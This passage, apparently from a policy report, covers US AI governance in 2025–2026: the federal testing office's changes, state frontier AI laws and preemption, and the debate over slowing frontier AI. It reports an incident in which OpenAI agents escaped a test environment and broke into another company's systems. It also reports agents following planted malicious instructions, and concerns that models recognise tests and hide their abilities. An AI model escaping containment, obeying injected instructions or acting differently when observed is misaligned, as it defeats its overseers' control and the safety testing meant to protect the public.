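That was broadly right about testing, but the department dropped more than the word "safety". It removed the authentication of AI-generated content from the list of tasks, along with any reference to AI systems evading human control. The office was to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as those involving cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. That wording matters because loss of control is the catastrophic risk that is hardest to demonstrate in advance. A tester can measure whether a model helps someone plan a chemical attack, but evidence that a model might one day escape its operators comes mostly from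 artificial laboratory scenarios.

The department also gave the office tasks that the 2023 institute did not have. It was to compare American AI with that of adversaries, look for hidden flaws and foreign influence in adversaries' systems, and resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. Resisting foreign regulation is an unusual job for a body that tests products. If the office finds a serious danger in an American model, it may now have to weigh how foreign regulators will use the finding.

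### More work under the AI Action Plan

Trump published the action plan on 23 July 2025. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) later summed it up as a call to remove onerous regulations that hold back American leadership in AI. Under the plan, CAISI was also to lead tests of frontier models for threats to national security, working with the developers and with agencies that understand cyber-attacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. It was to help build a lasting set of such tests, and the government was to prioritise hiring leading AI researchers.

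Another task was to study Chinese models for censorship and for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's talking points. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of models by the Chinese company DeepSeek. CAISI found that AI agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were processing. It also counted how often the models repeated misleading claims favoured by the Chinese government. The security finding is useful to any company choosing a model. The comparison also helped the administration's aim of selling American AI abroad, and Lutnick promoted it in those terms.

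The plan partly restored a subject missing from the June list. It called for the Defense Department's research agency, working with CAISI and the National Science Foundation, to fund research on how AI systems reach their outputs, how to control them and how to make them resist attack. The stated reason was that even developers do not fully understand how frontier models work, which makes the models hard to trust in defence. In 2025 the Republican administration was therefore prepared to fund work on controlling AI as long as that work served national security.

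### The order of June 2026

In early June 2026 Trump signed a further executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). In its first section he again refused to stifle innovation "with overly burdensome regulation", but he also took a step towards checking frontier models before release. Fatima Faisal Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, calls this approach "voluntary preclearance", because developers can bring a model to the government before release but do not have to. According to a machine-written summary in AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, the order also provides for classified benchmarks (secret tests for comparing models) and stronger protection against hacking.

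Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reported that the office plays a role in the administration's framework for testing frontier systems before deployment, but the size of that role is unclear. According to its own list of tasks, the office leads unclassified evaluations and coordinates with the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies on others. Other agencies therefore probably handle much of the classified testing, including the tests whose results would matter most for a decision to delay a model.

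In August the Trump administration finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models, but it had not released the framework when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* in September. By then members of Congress had attacked the administration's strategy as "ad-hoc", Patrick Tucker (2026) reported in Defense One's *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*. The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. In November the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, declined to produce the main documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

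It makes sense to keep the hazardous details of a test secret, but it is not obvious that the framework's basic rules should be secret too. Without seeing those rules, outsiders cannot tell which models the government tests, how long a test may delay a release, or what happens when a model does badly.

### Fewer reports and closer supervision

The office has also published less about its results. In June 2026 the administration told it to stop issuing public reports on the abilities of leading AI models, according to *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026), which relied on another outlet's unnamed sources. In August members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. By November the Associated Press was reporting that the office had stopped publishing its research, in a story ABC News carried as *Staff at the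 US center for AI safety* (2026).

The office still publishes methods and studies of Chinese models. After the reported instruction, it assessed GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June, and it lists the assessment on its website. On 24 November it asked for comments on a draft guide, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "Uplift" means how much better people can do something with AI than without it, which is central to judging whether a model would help an amateur make a weapon. But the office seems to have stopped publishing results on leading American models, which voters and legislators would need to judge the country's own developers.

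The institute's leadership was unstable over the same months. According to the Associated Press, the Commerce Department hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Arvind Raman then became acting director while continuing to head NIST.

Around April, Lutnick invited Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to help manage the office. On 12 October, Reuters relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the office's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the two men. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. In November, two former government officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked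 the office's leaders to report to it informally.

Critics fear that political appointees will soften or suppress findings to please the AI industry. Others argue that an office close to the president will have more influence, and perhaps more money. Both could be right. The second view has merit because a warning about a dangerous model is of little use unless it reaches someone who can act on it, and the Commerce Department had struggled even to keep a director in place. But the critics have the stronger case while the results stay secret, because nobody outside could tell whether the White House had changed them. Concerns about independence in Britain have mainly been about the institute's partners in industry and defence, while in the United States they are also about the president.

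### "Super Intelligence"

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed the executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), which tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". The law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) that the instruction covers new letters, websites, reports and policy documents. Existing laws, regulations and contracts keep their wording. Trump also told his science adviser to draft a legal definition. Stanciuc gives the deadline as 60 days in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (2026).

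For now, the new term covers everything that American law already called AI, meaning machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set. A program that recommends films can qualify. The official term is therefore far broader than the usual meaning of superintelligence. The two meanings are now easy to confuse, so a politician who wants to ban superintelligence has to explain that the ban would not cover everything the government calls by that name.

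NIST complied quickly. It last changed its general page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), the day after the order. By 12 October, when Reuters reported on the move to the White House, CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The renaming almost certainly happened in the two weeks after Trump's order and because of it. The order bans the old term from agency communications, and NIST gives no other reason on the office's own page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

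The office's tasks hardly changed. The list on that page follows the one from June 2025 almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". The office now works on voluntary standards with NIST staff in general, where the earlier list named NIST's Information Technology Laboratory. Trump's order gave it no new authority over companies, and in November the Associated Press still put its funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's.

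| | US AI Safety Institute | CAISI | CAISSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | November 2023 to June 2025 | June 2025 to autumn 2026 | Since autumn 2026 |
| Stated purpose | Standards for safety, security and testing; authentication of AI-generated content; test environments | Industry's main contact for testing and research; voluntary standards; American leadership | As for CAISI |
| Risks named | In Biden's order: weapons of mass destruction, cyber-attacks, evasion of human control | Cyber-attacks, biological and chemical weapons, hidden flaws and influence in adversaries' systems | As for CAISI |
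| Powers | Tests by agreement; a separate legal duty to report to the government ended in January 2025 | Tests by agreement | Tests by agreement |
| Budget | Up to $10 million for 2024 | $10 million a year | $10 million a year |

### Attempts to put the office into law

A commerce secretary can rename or reorganise the office at will because no law protects it. In April 2024 the Democratic senators Maria Cantwell and John Hickenlooper and the Republicans Todd Young and Marsha Blackburn introduced the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would have established the institute in law and kept its standards voluntary. The Senate's commerce committee approved the bill that July.

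In the House, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, proposed the AI Advancement and Reliability Act with support from Democrats. His bill would have set up a Center for AI Advancement and Reliability inside NIST. So at least one Republican supporter of the office was avoiding the word "safety" nine months before Lutnick dropped it from the office's name. The House science committee approved the bill in September 2024. Neither bill became law before that Congress ended.

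In June 2026 OpenAI proposed that Congress make CAISI the government's main institution for evaluating frontier models and for measuring progress towards recursive self-improvement. Submitting the most capable models before release, which had been voluntary, would become a legal duty for developers. In exchange, federal rules would override state laws. Khan, who examined the proposal clause by clause, points out that the duty would be weaker than it looks. CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline, which would happen more often if it had fewer staff.

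Khan also doubts that the office could yet do what OpenAI wanted. There is no agreed way to measure recursive self-improvement or loss of control, and OpenAI wanted CAISI to develop the methods together with the companies it would be measuring. Khan thinks the government could acquire the access and talent to do the job alone. She suggests that, with only about five frontier developers to assess, government testers might also be faster and more independent than the private auditors OpenAI wanted to bring in. Her argument depends on funding, however, because a $10 million office would find it hard to compete with those companies for staff or keep up with every model they release. Eight days after OpenAI's proposal, Anthropic proposed a stricter system under which the government could block or reverse the release of models that fail its tests.

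Obernolte returned to the subject that same month, publishing a discussion draft of a Great American AI Act with Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts. Over the summer they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which covers safety and transparency at the largest developers. *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (Trahan, 2026), published on 1 December, uses the office's new name and calls it the government's main AI testing office. It argues that oversight depends on having the right people and tools, and that the government should be able to order a pause when a developer fails to deal with a catastrophic risk. Trahan's party has not yet adopted the pause proposal. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in the November 2026 elections, so from January they will write the spending bills that fund the office, though Trump can still veto them.

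## Republican attempts to override state AI laws, 2025 to 2026

While the Trump administration was remaking the federal testing office, it was also trying to stop states from writing their own AI rules. An act of Congress can override state laws on the same subject, which is called preemption. New York and Illinois, for example, give a company 72 hours to report a serious safety incident involving a frontier model. The draft Great American AI Act of June 2026 would have replaced this deadline with a federal one of 15 days, or 24 hours if someone was in imminent danger of death or serious injury, and would have sent the reports to CAISI.

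Republicans first tried to add a ban on state AI laws to a budget bill, then to a defence bill. Trump then turned to the Justice Department, and a few House Republicans began working with Democrats on a federal standard. By December 2026, none of these efforts had overridden a state law on frontier AI.

### The frontier laws of three states

Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it has applied since January 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, days after Trump had ordered action against state AI laws. Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the three with the federal draft and finds that they share most of their structure. They cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold Biden used for his reporting requirement, and place the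 heaviest duties on companies with large revenues. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risk, protect their model weights from theft and decide whether to release a model or use it internally. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the authorities about critical safety incidents.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 | Great American AI Act draft |
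|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year | Every six months, by a licensed auditor |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $3 million for a repeated violation | $3 million for a repeated violation | $1 million per violation per day |
| Ownership details filed with the state | No | Yes | Yes | No |

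These are mostly disclosure requirements, and a company can meet them without doing much. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI calls the state laws important but limited in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026). He gives the example of xAI, which complies with the California law by publishing a bare framework in general terms. The Illinois audit should make empty promises harder to hide. However, the company chooses and pays its own auditor, and the law requires only "demonstrated competence" and accepted standards, though the field has few such standards. Bullock expects auditors to compete by giving their customers as little trouble as possible.

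Democrats controlled the legislatures in all three states, so the passage of the laws mainly shows what Democrats wanted. The Illinois bill, however, won nearly unanimous support, including from Republicans, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). This is the clearest recorded case of Republicans voting for rules against AI catastrophes, and it came six months after President Trump told states to stop regulating AI.

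### The ten-year ban in the budget bill

House Republicans put the first proposed ban on enforcing state AI laws into the One Big Beautiful Bill of 2025, a package of tax and spending measures. It would have stopped states for ten years from enforcing laws that restricted or regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. The ban would have covered hiring software and chatbots as well as frontier models, though states could still have enforced laws that made AI easier to use. Congress would have replaced the blocked state laws with almost no federal rules.

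Republicans put the ban in a budget bill because it needed only a simple majority in the Senate, where they held 53 of the 100 seats. Most other bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster. On 22 May 2025 the House passed the package by 215 votes to 214, with no Democratic votes in favour. The vote is poor evidence of members' views on AI, because they were voting mainly on taxes and health spending. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, said afterwards that she had not known the ban was in the bill and would have opposed it.

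In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas made the ban a condition for receiving certain federal broadband money, since budget bills may only contain measures that affect spending or revenue. He then agreed with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, to shorten the ban to five years and make exceptions for child safety and for artists. Blackburn withdrew from the deal within a day or so and moved to delete the ban. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, with only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voting to keep it.

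The size of that majority overstates Republican opposition to preemption. Once the compromise had collapsed, the ban could no longer pass, and even Cruz voted to remove it. The vote was also not a judgement on the frontier laws, since no governor had yet signed one, but it showed that senators of both parties would not take away the states' powers without offering something in return.

### Why some Republicans broke with their leaders

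A few days before the Senate vote, 17 Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, asked congressional leaders to drop the ban. They objected to the federal government taking over a state power and cancelling protections their legislatures had already passed. Blackburn's state, Tennessee, had a law against using AI to imitate a musician's voice without permission, and she did not want to lose it before Congress had passed protections for artists and children.

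Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, called preemption a subsidy to big technology companies. By June 2026 Republican lawmakers in other conservative states were condemning it and continuing with their own bills, according to *Congress set to unveil AI draft that would preempt state laws*. Their main concerns were children, artists, censorship and the power of large companies. Few of them cited catastrophic risk, so they should not all be counted as supporters of frontier AI regulation.

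Some would also accept preemption if the federal rules were strong enough. Blackburn has written her own federal bill, whose full title includes the words "Eliminating Regulatory Interstate Chaos". The Office of Sen. Marsha Blackburn's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section* begins its summary with a duty of care, which would require developers to prevent and reduce foreseeable harm to users. This would burden companies more than anything Cruz had proposed.

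### The defence bill and the executive order

Trump himself joined the effort in November 2025, declaring that the United States "MUST have one Federal Standard" instead of 50 state regimes (Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). Republican leaders looked for a way to attach a ban on state AI laws to the defence bill, which Congress passes every year and members are reluctant to hold up. Trahan describes it as the same ban that the Senate had rejected in July. The leaders gave up in early December before either chamber had voted on it, so there is no record of how many Republicans would have supported it.

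On 11 December Trump signed the order on a national policy framework for AI. Because a president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, he told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, for example on the ground that they unconstitutionally regulate trade between states. The Commerce Department was to list the laws it considered too burdensome, and states with such laws could lose broadband money and other grants. The administration promised not to target laws that protect children and consumers or prevent fraud.

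The order targeted any state AI law that was more than "minimally burdensome", not a fixed list, so it could include the frontier laws if the administration read it that way. ABC News reported that by mid-June 2026 the White House had given no sign of suing a state or withholding money, and that state legislators had introduced more AI bills than the year before. In October, Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* described a court fight over Colorado's AI law as the test case. That law covers automated decisions about people, so the outcome may not settle much for rules on catastrophic risk.

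### The Great American AI Act

In 2026 the White House urged Congress to replace the state laws, and Jay Obernolte, who had backed the 2025 ban, set out to write a bill that Democrats could support. Bullock reports that Obernolte spent months looking for a Democratic partner before Lori Trahan agreed, citing the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos. They published a discussion draft on 4 June. Republicans Scott Franklin and Erin Houchin and Democrats Suhas Subramanyam and Scott Peters joined them (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026).

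The draft would have overridden for three years any state law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Development meant everything a developer does before release, including setting training goals, training the model and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. States would have kept their general laws, such as those on fraud, and their rules on how people use AI. In return, the largest developers would have faced federal duties similar to those in the state laws. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, CAISI would have licensed the auditors and received up to $100 million a year, ten times its budget.

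The three frontier laws would clearly have been overridden. The effect on other state laws depends on how judges would read "specifically regulating", a phrase that no existing preemption law uses. Bullock thinks they would consider a law's practical effect as well as its wording. He cites a case in which the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain pork because it worked as an order to slaughterhouses, which only the federal government could give. By the same reasoning, a state could not ban the sale of chatbots that lack a particular kind of training.

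On this reading, the draft would also have cancelled Colorado's rules on automated decisions and parts of a Texas law against developing AI to produce child abuse images. It might also have cancelled Idaho's law on chatbots and children, because companies may have to train their models differently to comply. Houchin said that states would keep their power to protect children, but the draft did not guarantee this. That doubt was bound to lose it support among the Republicans who had opposed the 2025 ban.

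It also had little support from either party's leaders. On the day of its release, the House Democrats' AI commission said it did "not meet the enormity of the moment" (House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy's *STATEMENT* (2026)). On the Republican side, the White House had been sceptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

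### The case for one national standard

Companies sell the same model in every state, so in practice the strictest state can set the rules for the whole country, including for people who never voted for its legislators. Companies must also track 50 legislatures, and two states could one day make demands that no single model can satisfy. Houchin argued that such a patchwork would hold American companies back and let China overtake them. Small firms would probably find the patchwork hardest to manage, since they have less money for lawyers.

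These arguments apply better to state AI law in general than to the frontier laws. A start-up that builds a hiring tool may well face several conflicting state rules. But California, New York and Illinois require nearly the same things, and a company can satisfy all three by meeting the shortest deadline and hiring an auditor. Few small firms train models above the threshold. Those that grow towards it could still have trouble with audits and tests, which Khan says would act as a tollbooth for start-ups entering the frontier tier under OpenAI's similar plan for a federal standard.

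Trahan considers the argument about China disproved, since California's SB 53 has been in force all year and the state is still home to many of the leading AI companies. The point is fair, but SB 53 is a light law, and less than a year of experience with it is too little to judge what 50 stricter state laws would do.

The most persuasive reason for a federal law is that the federal government has the classified intelligence, staff and legal reach to deal with a dangerous model, and no state does. Bullock argues that without a law, the federal government will improvise. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from the public. The department used powers that Congress had designed for other purposes, and Anthropic had no proper procedure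 for contesting the decision.

This is an argument for federal rules, but Congress could adopt them as a minimum and let states go further. Bullock supported much of the draft but thought its preemption clause made it harmful on balance, mainly because it would block laws that states might need to pass by 2029. Khan warned of a gap if Congress blocks state law before the federal system works. The draft risked such a gap because the first federal audits could have come as late as a year after it became law. The three-year limit on preemption also applied to the federal transparency duties, which would have expired unless Congress renewed them, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (2026).

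### The FRONTIER Act and the position in December 2026

Obernolte, Trahan and the same four colleagues introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. Instead of the broad clause on development, it would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers for independent audits, incident reports and transparency about catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the laws the bill targets, and says that states could still protect minors and regulate how people use AI. The bill is close to the trade that Bullock had called reasonable, in which Congress replaces the three frontier laws with stronger federal versions and leaves other state laws alone.

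The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve weapons, a crime or cyber-attack without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping the control of its developer or user. If such a risk is imminent, the commerce secretary could suspend the model's development, release or internal use, initially for up to 45 days. None of the three state laws includes such a power. Three House Republicans have backed the bill, including Houchin, who had warned in June about overregulation. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), she referred to a system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week and said such incidents should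 not stay secret.

Safety campaigners were still unhappy with the preemption clause. Americans for Responsible Innovation also complained, in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, that the bill gave whistleblowers no way to report violations. In September, McDaniel's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026) described lawmakers as more willing to regulate AI but identified no quick route to a law. The bill was then still in committee (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026), and it will lapse when this Congress ends in January unless both chambers pass it first.

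As of December 2026, the three state laws still stand, as does Trump's order against burdensome state laws. Hochul wants to build on the RAISE Act, and California is preparing to certify the independent evaluators who work with frontier companies. Trahan, a Democrat whose party won both chambers of Congress in November, is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to give evaluators a permanent place inside the largest companies and require developers to report near misses. Trump would have to sign any such bill, or Congress would need two-thirds majorities to override his veto. He has asked for a single federal standard since November 2025, so preemption is probably the most valuable thing Democrats can offer him in exchange for strict rules.

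## The United States, September to December 2026: whether to slow frontier AI

The FRONTIER Act had been in a House committee for seven weeks when the heads of the largest American AI companies called for slower progress. President Donald Trump replied that the danger was a hoax. The debate in Washington had been about audits and incident reports. It now also covered whether companies should keep building more powerful models at the same speed. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, but they had not agreed on what to do about the pace of development.

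### An escape, a resignation and an essay

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their controlled environment and broke into a system belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Most earlier evidence of AI escaping human control had come from artificial laboratory scenarios. The incident alarmed lawmakers and led to new demands for regulation (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*).

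In early September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and wrote on X that the people building AI sincerely believed "it could kill us all by the end of the decade". Coxon expected superhuman systems that could "hack anything" and acquire real power and resources. Coxon also saw no sign of progress slowing. Within days, a senior Anthropic researcher put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade at about 10%, according to Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026).

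On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay called "We must pace the frontier". *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) quotes the essay's main demands. Amodei wanted companies to improve their models' abilities more slowly, and wanted every frontier developer to behave as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it. He also proposed giving independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees.

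Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI competes with Anthropic, replied that "Dario is right". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, also agreed and promised to let in evaluators on the same terms. Altman later said that pacing did not mean stopping, and that progress would still be rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be". The companies were therefore asking for a slowdown rather than a pause or a ban.

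The July incident is the strongest evidence here because it actually happened, but it does not show that OpenAI was unable to shut its agents down. Bill Gates made that distinction when he told NBC that AI systems could not yet seize computers by themselves and resist being switched off. He preferred mandatory monitoring to shutdown devices. The 10% estimate is a personal judgement that nobody can check. It matters politically because it came from inside a company that would lose money if the public believed it and demanded a halt.

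Some researchers thought Amodei had asked for too little. Dan Selsam, who works on improving models at OpenAI, warned that models were becoming so good at recognising their situation that testers were losing the ability to see how they behave when they think nobody is watching. If he is right, slowing down will help only if researchers use the extra time to find a better way to build or test models.

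### Trump's case against a slowdown

Trump rejected the warnings at once. On 13 September, on a visit to Ireland, he said "a lot of negative forces" were bringing up things that would not happen, and said, "Whoever wins AI wins." The next day he posted several messages on his social network, Truth Social. In one, he called the idea of AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity, and all other things bad" a hoax, and said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president with a high IQ (Shalev, 2026, *Trump rejects the AI rules the AIs themselves asked for*). In another, he alleged a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres that pleased only China.

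Apart from calling AI safety fears a hoax, Trump makes an argument about power. An American law binds American companies, so if Congress slows them and China does not slow its own, the lead passes to a rival government, and the world may end up with equally dangerous systems controlled by people whom American voters cannot remove. Trump also called AI and data centres the greatest engine of economic development in history, as Stan (2026) reports in *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*. He told his followers that China's president, Xi Jinping, had recently promised not to obstruct AI, but gave no source. Doescher (2026), in *Trump understands the real risk is if AI isn't powerful enough*, made a similar case in the conservative *Washington Examiner*.

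Amodei answers the China argument by saying that democracies can gain time for themselves. According to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus*, he would accept a verifiable pause if it were "truly global" and included China, which he thought unlikely. Failing that, he wanted democracies to regulate AI strongly and hold China back through controls on chip exports, better security at the laboratories, and a crackdown on distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. The plan depends on the American lead being long enough to allow a slowdown, and on the government enforcing the export controls well. Trump's officials were preparing talks with China that same month, but if Amodei is right about the lead, the United States could slow down without waiting for a treaty.

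Trump's second argument rested on suspicion of the companies. He asked when in the history of business the leaders of an industry had called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) describes venture capitalists and other supporters of the president who saw the safety alarms as an attempt by the dominant firms to secure favourable rules. Economists call this regulatory capture. A heavy rule may protect the firm that asked for it, because smaller rivals struggle more with the cost.

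David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, said he supported Amodei and Altman's decision to be responsible if their unreleased models frightened them, but told them to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He argued that their companies set the frontier, so they could slow it by agreeing not to build superintelligence. Doing so would earn them goodwill for the next conversation, he said, but making their restraint depend on the regulations they preferred would look like blackmail.

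This is a good reply to any company that believes its next model is unsafe, because no law forces it to train or release that model. It is less convincing as a reply to the problem Amodei described, which concerns the whole industry. A company that slows down alone loses customers, staff and investors to its rivals, and may have no effect on the overall pace. If rivals agreed to hold back their products, they could also be sued under competition law. A government can remove both obstacles by applying one rule to everyone.

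Sacks soon got part of what he had asked for. On 29 September, after a White House summit with technology executives, Trump signed the order renaming AI "Super Intelligence", and the executives signed an accord of their own (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as a "morally binding" pact on self-regulation. Nobody can sue a company for breaking a purely moral obligation, so the pact relies on the goodwill that Trump and Sacks had questioned two weeks earlier.

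The claim that the danger is a hoax is the weakest part of Trump's position, and the rest of his position does not depend on it. Someone can believe that AI could escape human control and still think that the United States must develop it first, or that AI companies cannot be trusted to write the rules. Several Republicans took roughly that view.

### Vance and Johnson

Vice President JD Vance and House Speaker Mike Johnson both opposed new federal rules in September. News reports placed them on Trump's side, but neither repeated everything Trump had said about the danger.

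Vance compared AI that its makers cannot control to Frankenstein's monster. "If you're going to create Frankenstein, don't come to the government" and ask for regulation, he told the companies. He said anyone building such a thing should look inward and stop. Hashim and colleagues consider this softer than Trump's position and slightly more pessimistic about the technology. Taken literally, Vance demanded more of the companies than Amodei had, since he wanted them to stop a dangerous project rather than slow it, but he left the decision to them. His remarks were a change from his February 2025 speech in Paris, which did not discuss people losing control of AI.

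Johnson agreed with Sacks that the companies could slow down without Congress, and he rejected an emergency moratorium. On 13 September he said on NBC that he would recall the House for a vote on regulation "if we had the solution", but that Congress should not rush into rules it did not yet understand. He wanted Trump, the leaders of Congress and the heads of the main AI companies to meet first and work out a common approach to safety.

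Two days later Johnson defended the word "hoax" by saying Trump meant only that people were "not all going to be dead in 10 years". Trump had also called "all other things bad" a hoax. Johnson was denying one particular forecast, a position that is easier to defend than Trump's broader claim and leaves room for a safety law later. He also pointed out that the election was 49 days away. The House then adjourned early and did not plan to return until after the election. That week it had passed a bill on the cost of electricity for data centres, which did not address catastrophic risk.

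The administration may have been less united in private. Raw Story's *Existential threat divides White House* (2026) relayed a report that officials had quietly split over whether to rein in AI.

### The Republicans who disagreed

The television network MS NOW asked Republican lawmakers about Trump's statements in the week he made them, and more than a dozen said they took the risks of AI seriously. Senator Thom Tillis of North Carolina said "It's not a hoax" and advised anyone telling the president otherwise to look at what Anthropic and other companies had seen. Representative Ralph Norman of South Carolina also disagreed with the word "hoax", and Representative Jeff Van Drew of New Jersey told colleagues not to be "cavalier". Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana raised the "Terminator risk", that AI systems might become something like an independent species without human values. Republican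 senators rarely describe loss of control so directly.

Senator Kevin Cramer of North Dakota called Trump's stance "the least popular position in America". He objected partly on electoral grounds, and Hashim and colleagues argue that Republicans in close races were moving away from the president for the same reason. They cite Senator Susan Collins of Maine, who wanted to balance the promise of AI with its risks, and Mike Rogers, the party's Senate candidate in Michigan. Rogers, a Trump ally, said Amodei's warning had convinced him that "we must slow down development" so that government could catch up.

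Elections cannot explain all of it, because Cramer, Kennedy, Tillis and Josh Hawley of Missouri were not on the ballot in 2026. Hawley had opened an investigation into AI's "existential risk" and, with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, introduced a bill to create a federal programme for evaluating advanced AI systems. Hawley and Representative Nick Langworthy of New York were among those who told MS NOW that Congress had a legitimate role in regulating the technology.

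John Thune of South Dakota was the most important Republican who wanted some rules, because as Senate majority leader he had a large say in what came to a vote. He was working with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar on a bill that would require companies to test for and report catastrophic risks. Politico reported on 11 September, a day before Amodei's essay, that the bill faced an impasse. Testing and reporting do not slow development by themselves, so Thune's position was closer to California's and New York's laws than to Rogers's position.

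Other Republicans concentrated on ways to switch a system off. Kennedy introduced the AI Emergency Button Act, which would have required developers to build systems that people could shut down in an emergency. The Senate blocked it in September. In the House, Nathaniel Moran of Texas worked with the California Democrat Ted Lieu on the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to suspend them, and would let the homeland security secretary, the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence intervene if a system was causing harm. Mike Lawler of New York and the Democrat Josh Gottheimer proposed a Stop Rogue AI Act, under which NIST would write standards for tracking AI agents, identifying who runs them and withdrawing their access.

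These bills fit Republican views better than a slowdown does, because they let companies build what they like while providing ways to deal with systems that go wrong. A shutdown switch would help in a case like the July incident if somebody noticed it in time. It would help less against the systems that Coxon and Selsam fear, which might recognise a test and hide their abilities until people depended on them.

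Some on the right also broke with Trump because they distrusted the companies. Steve Bannon, his former strategist, appeared with Senator Bernie Sanders in Washington on 15 September to argue for curbs on AI. Representative Thomas Massie of Kentucky, who is leaving Congress, doubted that it could regulate an industry whose executives write the rules and pay for campaigns. He hoped for a president and cabinet secretaries who would end that influence.

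MS NOW found that most Republicans agreed the party's position should not be Trump's but struggled to say what it should be. By the usual ranking of evidence, the party's position in December was still Trump's, because the dissent came from individual members, none of whom had cast a recorded vote to slow frontier AI.

### Urgency among Democrats

Democrats were divided before the warnings. In June, Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) described one group that wanted to compromise with Republicans and another that wanted sweeping regulation. The events of September made nearly all Democrats want to act quickly but did not settle that disagreement.

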